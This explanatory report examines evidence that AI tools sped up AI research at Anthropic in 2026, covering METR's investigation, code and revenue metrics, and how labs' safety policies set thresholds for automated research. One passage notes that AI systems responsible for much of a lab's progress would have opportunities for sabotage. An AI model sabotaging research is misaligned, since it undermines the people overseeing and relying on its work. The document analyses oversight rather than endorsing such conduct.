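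The formula assumes that researchers can partly replace other work with more code. Kwa checked how much the answer depends on this by varying the elasticity of substitution. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The differences in coding time and gain per hour nearly cancel, so the uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

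The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code an experiment depends on. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had access. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would otherwise be, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2.

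Other code does something new but of little importance. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun, whereas the model assumes that they divide their time to produce the most research.

Kwa's central estimate is still an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of only 1.6, nearly the same as Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos.

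The main reason for a higher estimate is that Kwa's model leaves out any speed-up from AI outside coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

AI's help with choosing what to do next is harder to judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful path and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

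A change in who writes code could also distort an average per engineer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), reduces that concern by following the same employees over time, and finds that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. It also shows that the extra output is held up by the limited time employees have to read it. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

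Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. Both figures suggest that more code can't easily replace other work.

### When the count reaches 45

Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the securities filing that Infobae described. The count seems to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, though the earlier figure counted merged code, so the two measures may differ slightly.

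Kwa's method gives a narrow range at 8 because of a mathematical coincidence, since the effect of the elasticity almost vanishes when output has grown about 7.4-fold. Applying the same equations to a 45-fold increase gives very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 times | 550 times as much | 4% |
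| 1 | 6.7 times | 45 times as much | 50% |
| 2 | 12.2 times | 23 times as much | 96% |

The first row requires an extraordinary gain per hour, and in the last, researchers do almost nothing but code. The middle row is less strange, but it counts every new line of code as equal to one from 2024, which becomes harder to believe as agents write more code that nobody has time to read. The 45-fold figure therefore shows that Anthropic uses AI far more than before, but it is a poor measure of how much more research the company gets done.

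Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models and covers work done under human supervision.

If Claude had fully taken over 26% of the old workload and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The true uplift could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if supervision takes a lot of time or if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

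### Whether more code becomes more software

Two studies from 2026 followed code further towards a finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

That is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken. But developers told to double a number can meet the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, and a company rarely reverses a change just because it is unimportant.

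Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Their figures imply that releases grew roughly as the fourth root of coding activity, since 2.8 to the power of one quarter is about 1.3. If research at Anthropic responded to code in the same way, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much research, compared with 2.8 times in Kwa's simplest model. The comparison is rough because a release can come months after the code, and research labs often write code for a single experiment with no plan to release it.

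The two results are compatible because AI can double the number of acceptable changes developers make while a later step, such as review, testing or deciding what users want, limits how much software they finish. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

Anthropic also reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors was a real improvement, but its value is difficult to estimate. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so adding four years to the engineer's output would overstate what the company gained.

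### Revenue

Todd calls revenue the hardest measure to game because a lab can't make customers pay, whereas it can raise its code count by generating more code. Competition from open-weight models tends to keep prices below what the tools are worth to customers, so revenue is more likely to understate than overstate the value of AI.

Converting revenue into a pace of progress is much harder. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an 81-fold annualised rate. Its models had improved, but it was also taking market share from OpenAI. A customer who switches labs adds to the new lab's revenue even if the industry's best model hasn't changed. A small improvement can also bring a large gain in revenue if it makes a model the best choice for a common job.

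Computing power also limits sales, because a lab has to run its models for every customer. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so fast, since too little computing power was available and the company could raise its prices only so far. A lab without spare chips might build a much better model and earn little more from it until new data centres open. A lab that acquires a lot of chips can increase its sales without improving its models, by serving customers it used to turn away.

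Revenue growth slowed later in the year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), from Fortune, reports that revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. At annual rates, growth fell from about 35-fold to less than fivefold. METR's investigation covered part of the same quarter and still found models improving about twice as fast as before. Revenue and capability can therefore change at very different rates over a few months, partly because customers pay only for released models.

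Todd also suggests watching the price of compute. In early 2026, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates that one chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI workers became as useful as people who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid up the rent until it was much closer to the value of the work. A single lab can't easily fake this market price, but the 30% rise that Todd noted could also have come from a surge in the use of coding tools, even if models weren't improving any faster.

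### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

Anthropic's claim of a 45-fold rise in code appeared in a securities filing. A lab that is raising money or selling shares benefits if investors believe its technology is improving unusually fast, so it has a reason to choose impressive measures. However, a company that misstates facts in such a filing risks being sued.

Labs also have reasons to report small speed-ups, because evidence of rapid acceleration can lead to regulation and can trigger demanding commitments under their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for a doubled pace of progress, so estimating a speed-up just under twofold has different consequences from estimating one just over it.

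The system card for Mythos Preview reported that staff felt four times as productive, but that AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress. Both can be true because research needs compute as well as labour. However, the card estimated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold productivity uplift, ten times the one observed, while Greenblatt's model requires only about a 5.3-fold uplift. A lab that assumes uplift has little effect on progress can therefore report a large uplift and still remain below its threshold for the pace of progress.

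Labs can also have political reasons to emphasise speed. Brinsa notes that when Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September, his first concern was AI's growing role in building its successors. A large acceleration makes that call more persuasive, so Anthropic's statements about its pace may not all be biased in the same direction.

Readers can allow for a lab's motives by asking how likely it would be to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose a lab would announce a large speed-up 90% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because investors like the news. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a reader's confidence that the speed-up is real from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that admitting a speed-up would force the lab to delay a product, so it would admit one 50% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't.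 That admission has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the same reader's confidence from 50% to 83%.

### Four tests for a claimed acceleration

A claim deserves more confidence if someone names the measure before the result is known. In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos would have a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success, and called this a key thing to watch. METR's May figure was double the previous record but only about half Todd's prediction. If Todd had waited for the result, it would have been easy to present the doubling as confirmation.

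Outsiders should also do the measuring, and ideally choose the questions and the sample. Many of Anthropic's figures rely on Claude to judge Claude. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. The company did check for bias in its test of next steps, and the low score on moments when researchers had chosen well suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring models. For surveys, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they may be less biased than employees judging their own work.

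The gain should appear on tasks that the lab didn't select or train for. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test has stayed the same, so the results can be compared across models, but Anthropic warns that they don't represent a speed-up in real training.

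Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' success didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

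Finally, the acceleration should be visible in results as well as activity. Lines of code, agent hours and numbers of experiments can grow without producing a better model any sooner. Even if the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had kept rising in the autumn, that would have shown only that people were trying more ideas. A more direct test is whether a lab's algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than it used to. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress, but Bot Mutiny reports that they were among the evidence METR could not describe publicly.

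## METR's investigation inside Anthropic in 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Public scores and staff surveys had not answered either question. METR could also look at Anthropic's unreleased models and at records of the computing power and people used to develop them.

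### What METR could see

The investigation took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a fuller list from METR that also includes measures of pretraining, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model.

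Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa says it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer, so METR had to rely on the company's scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

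METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The agreement allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### How much faster the index rose

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. (These are AECI points, which aren't interchangeable with points on the public index.)

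According to Brinsa, the interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models in the fit. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because the fit estimates difficulty and capability together. If an analyst assumes that very hard tasks are rare, the fit pulls its difficulty estimates for the hardest tasks towards the average, so models that solve them get less credit and recent progress looks slower. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up, and the 95% interval doesn't reflect that possibility. But the range doesn't show how many of the alternatives came out near 1.1 and how many near 2.

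Saturation makes the newest scores less reliable too, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, moving from 98% to 99% takes almost 18 times as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to 51%, so a one-point scoring error near the top can substantially change a model's estimated capability. Mistakes in the answer key could also hold a perfect model at 98% and make it look weaker than it is. Saturation could therefore hide an acceleration as well as exaggerate one.

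When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs', in which case 1.4 understates it. Epoch AI's public scores give a ratio of 1.3 to 1.7, depending on which Anthropic model comes last. That is closer to 1.4, but those scores end in August and include no unreleased models.

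METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The public index shows such a lull between February and September 2025. Compared with the rate before the lull, Anthropic's pace up to Fable 5 is 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.7.

METR's headline figure of "about twice" is a separate judgement, based partly on internal evidence that the team couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. That range isn't a confidence interval, because nobody calculated it from a formula. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks matches progress on wider real-world work.

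### A jump at Mythos, a steeper slope, or both

Mythos Preview looks like a jump in the level of capability, and a straight line fitted across such a jump comes out too steep. On Anthropic's index, Mythos was about six months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the old rate of 15 points a year, six months of progress is 7.5 points and two months is 2.5, so the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos was about 5 points more than it would have been at that rate.

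If those 5 points were a one-time gain, the other 24 of the 29 points that Anthropic gained in a year would be steady progress, at 1.6 times the old rate. By this rough calculation, a one-time jump could explain a good deal of the measured speed-up, but not most of it.

The unreleased models scored higher than they would have if progress had returned to its old slope after Mythos. They are the best evidence of more than a one-time jump, and METR concluded that they made a lasting change in the trend the more plausible explanation.

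A jump and a smaller slope change are still compatible. dprkay's chart has both, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The chart left out the Sonnet models, which are smaller than the Opus models. dprkay doubted that Mythos could have sped up research as soon as staff got it, since researchers need time to learn to use a new tool and then to train the next model. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69.

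Those ratios are within METR's 95% interval, so the redrawn charts don't contradict its estimate, but they do change what to expect next. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant, the coming year should look like the last one. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, in which case it may still be rising.

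The scores aren't enough to settle this. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones. Their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, so they may add little independent evidence about the trend. dprkay also acknowledges that the apparent bends could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

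Another of dprkay's charts suggests that the recent rates can't all last. Without the Mythos models, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates the two lines would soon meet, so either Opus progress must slow down or Mythos progress must speed up. Anthropic may have trained its newer Opus models partly on Mythos's output. Some of the Opus gains would then be catch-up, which would end once the smaller Opus models matched the larger Mythos models. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

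### Why METR rules out training compute

More training compute makes models better every year, but it makes them improve faster only if compute starts growing faster. A lab that multiplies its training compute by four every year gets the same boost each time. METR reviewed Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic must therefore have gotten more out of each unit of compute, for example through better algorithms or data.

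dprkay found this hard to square with Mythos, which was so much better than Opus 4.7 that a big increase in compute seemed the natural explanation. It was also the one that Todd had favoured in the spring, along with a fluke. One solution is that Mythos was on the compute trend and the Opus models released around it were well below it.

For example, suppose the largest training run a lab can do grows steadily from 100 units of compute to 400 over a year. The lab trains a model on all 100 units at the start, two more on 120 units each during the year, and a final one on all 400 at the end. Its models' scores would barely move and then leap. If Anthropic followed this pattern, METR's finding would hold for the trend over the whole period, but much of the leap at Mythos would still come from compute.

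### Where the 80% comes from

With training compute excluded, the main candidate explanations for the current acceleration are AI tools, hiring and changes in how Anthropic trains its models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls that guess substantially uncertain. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this, so outsiders can see only parts of the argument.

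In one interview that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried. With AI, they now test far more ideas. Others gave different explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the two biggest. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

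Steady growth in staff, like steady growth in training compute, supports a steady pace of progress. Hiring could explain a faster pace only if the number of researchers had started growing faster or the new recruits were unusually good. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers at Anthropic grows 1.5- to twofold a year, which is no faster than the two- to threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for lab staff in general. Headcount alone therefore looks like a weak explanation.

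AI's contribution comes mainly from helping people do research. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI is closer to making such contributions than METR thinks, the true acceleration could be higher than METR estimates.

"80% of the acceleration" can mean two things. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If the causes multiply, AI alone would have raised it to 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. The 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts is close to the second figure. Under the second formula, with the same 80%, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would imply 1.2 from AI, and an overall speed-up of 3 would imply 2.4, so the uncertainty about the total matters far more than the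 choice of formula.

METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and the public record supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at only about 2. Cotra weights labour and compute equally, and on that basis an uplift of 2 would make overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, far short of a doubling. The tools available the previous autumn were weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was late to expand reasoning training, which could explain the rest of the speedup.

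AI could be the main cause of the faster pace now even if it wasn't in late 2025. Suppose that in late 2025 AI tools added 25% to Anthropic's old pace and other factors added 75%. By October 2026, AI tools add 80% and the other factors, now nearly exhausted, add 20%. The pace is double the old one at both dates, so the scores follow a single straight line even though the main cause has changed. Refitting the AECI couldn't reveal this change, so METR's 80% must rest on other evidence, most of which isn't public.

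### How independent METR was

METR took no payment from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free tokens (units of model use). It used most of Anthropic's tokens to analyse data for the assessment. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

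Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quotes an earlier METR disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

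Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside labs to verify their safety commitments. Evaluators need much less authority to measure the pace of progress than to verify commitments. For METR's estimate of that pace, the main worry is whether its ties biased the result. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, since Anthropic had reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain why it found one.

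The team's small size seems a more serious limit, because two and a half people working from records that Anthropic chose to share would have had trouble noticing what was missing.

### What outsiders can check

| METR's finding | What outsiders can use | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast | METR's chart and the public ECI | The internal tests behind each score |
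| Training compute did not cause it | Outside estimates of Anthropic's spending | Anthropic's own compute data |
| AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up | Comments from researchers | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | General arguments about compute and research | METR's analysis of bottlenecks |

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

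Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine. The redactions are little help in estimating the size of the speed-up, because a company would want to hide useful methods whether they had raised its pace by 30% or tripled it.

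In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR could read, included uncertainty that the public version left out. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

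Brinsa adds that METR used numbers in the private version to calculate the speed-up behind one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

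Some internal data has come out since. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, a month after OpenAI released its own. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Outsiders can now follow one stage of Anthropic's training without relying on benchmarks or METR. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the curve can't show whether a late expansion of that training started the speed-up.

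## The baselines written into labs' safety policies

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline. The choice matters because the company plans to strengthen its safeguards once AI doubles the pace of AI development. Those safeguards would be delayed if the baseline were too high, or triggered by ordinary progress if it were too low.

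### Anthropic's July 2026 threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It has a threshold for automated research because a big enough acceleration in AI could very quickly bring on the other dangers the policy covers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A model can come closer to replacing researchers without scoring much higher on the AECI. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, but was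 only 1.5 points ahead on the index. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic adds that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

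The recent pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. Using the fastest rate keeps a slow stretch from making later progress look dramatic. METR's average includes the slow months of 2025, so its estimate of 1.9 doesn't quite measure what the policy requires. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic gained 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Double that would be 31 points a year, and Anthropic's pace up to Fable 5 was 22.

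The baseline depends on when AI's help became significant, which Anthropic doesn't say. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that the AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 a year afterwards. If AI was already helping significantly by then, the threshold is about 30 points a year, which Anthropic has almost reached. If the first months of the faster pace count as progress without AI, the threshold could be nearly 60. That higher threshold is hard to defend, because three generations from late 2025 (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview) run into the spring of 2026, when staff were already reporting a fourfold uplift.

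The policy requires less certainty about the cause than about the pace. It only has to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard, and a much lower figure would too. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a lab that doubled its pace once and was expected to stay there might not qualify.

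### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set a threshold for growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, whichever lab had built it. The threshold would be met if that compute grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.6 times as fast as the 81-fold growth that the current policy gives only as an illustration.

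The old baseline had fixed dates, so nobody had to decide when AI began to contribute. Because it described the whole industry, one lab could speed up a great deal without crossing it, as long as another lab had the best model.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised this threshold twice since. In April, it said readers had found its language about doubling the rate of progress unclear, and it published a clearer definition. The July revision addressed a harder case, where AI helps a great deal but the overall pace doesn't rise.

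Suppose a lab's pace would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 as the easy ideas ran out, but AI tools keep it at 10. The lab is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before, so it has not crossed the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic argues that AI's help could continue to just offset the growing difficulty of research, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The lab would still depend on AI for half its progress, which gives the AI systems opportunities for sabotage, but Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold that doesn't depend on the pace.

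Mowshowitz objects to companies rewriting thresholds as their models approach them. Companies were originally supposed to agree in advance what they would do if a threshold was crossed, but Mowshowitz now expects labs to get around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. The suspicion is reasonable, because the July revision took effect a week before the date covered by Anthropic's next risk report. But the revision probably made little difference to that report, since it excluded only labs whose pace was steady or slowing, and Anthropic's was rising. Mowshowitz considers the new wording on automated research harder to follow but acceptable.

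### Fixed and rolling reference periods

A fixed reference period uses the same dates for every later comparison, while a rolling one moves forward, for example by always using the previous year. In the invented example below, lab A doubles its pace every year and lab B does so only once.

| Year | Lab A's pace | Against last year | Against year 1 | Lab B's pace | Against last year | Against year 1 |
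|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | 10 | | |
| 2 | 20 | 2 times | 2 times | 20 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 40 | 2 times | 4 times | 20 | 1 time | 2 times |
| 4 | 80 | 2 times | 8 times | 20 | 1 time | 2 times |

With a rolling period, lab A gets the same result in year 4 as in year 2, though it is moving four times as fast. Lab B looks normal again after a year. A lab that sped up by 50% every year would never reach a rolling threshold of two, but by year 3 it would be moving 2.25 times as fast as in year 1.

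A fixed period has the opposite fault, because Lab B stays above the threshold permanently even if a single improvement in its training methods, unrelated to automation, put it there. Anthropic's conditions about the cause and about further acceleration are meant to exclude such cases.

Anthropic's baseline works much like a fixed one, because it excludes any period with significant help from AI. The choice of baseline matters for anyone who repeats METR's investigation. If Anthropic keeps its current pace until October 2027, an evaluator who compares it with the previous twelve months will find no change.

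### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level measures uplift, and a model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A superhuman AI research scientist would meet the "Critical" level. So would a pace at which a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), if that pace lasted for several months.

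The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level applies once developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. The automation level applies to a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

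The table sets out the tests that concern pace.

| Policy | Measure | Reference period | Factor | How long the faster pace must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Effective compute of the world's best model | Early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 | One year, observed or projected |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Fastest stretch of at least three model generations without significant AI help, and the rate expected without it | 2 | No minimum |
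| OpenAI, April 2025 | Time needed for a generational improvement | 2024 | 5 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress | "Historical rates" | No number | No minimum |

The same lab can pass one test and fail another. A hypothetical lab always has the world's best model. It gains 10 points a year through 2024, 20 in 2025 because of a new training method, and 30 in 2026 because of AI tools. On speed alone, it passes Anthropic's 2025 test, since 30 is three times its average before 2025. It fails Anthropic's current test if its 2025 progress spanned three model generations, because 30 is only 1.5 times 20. It fails OpenAI's test, which would require 50. Google DeepMind's assessors could justify either a pass or a fail.

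A threshold of five times the 2024 pace is much harder to dispute on the grounds of noisy data than a threshold of twice that pace, but it is reached later. OpenAI's example of the fivefold speedup is a generation in four weeks, which would take ten weeks at twice the 2024 pace.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published a risk report in mid-August that covered its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the public claim of a less than twofold speed-up was relative to research without AI. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so an outsider can't check the claim by fitting a trend line to past scores.

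Zinner (2026) quotes more of Anthropic's reasoning in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend, but it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. This gave it some reason to say that it had not yet reached the threshold.

METR calculated the speed-up of 1.97 in the private version from a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before finished models improve. In Anthropic's own example, effective compute would grow about 76-fold a year at that pace, compared with 81-fold at a speed-up of 2. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to distinguish the two, so "less than 2" was accurate, but readers could learn little from it about how close the company was to 2.

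According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. The two organisations disagreed less about whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR called it plausible that they had, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If there is, say, a 40% chance that a lab has crossed a threshold, "not crossed" is the better guess, but an early warning is supposed to prompt action before the probability reaches 50%.

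METR also published the review late, on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. At 29 points a year, the AECI would have risen about nine points in that time, a rise that used to take seven months. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because METR was still collecting evidence until the end of October.

### Met on expectation

Anthropic's statements changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of its securities filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on current models.

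The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report's assessment covers a single model, while the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

Cotra had gone further on 6 November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra correctly described the policy's baseline as the fastest sustained rate, but METR's public estimate uses an average. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on evidence that METR couldn't publish, or on the part of the policy that lets Anthropic act on what it expects.

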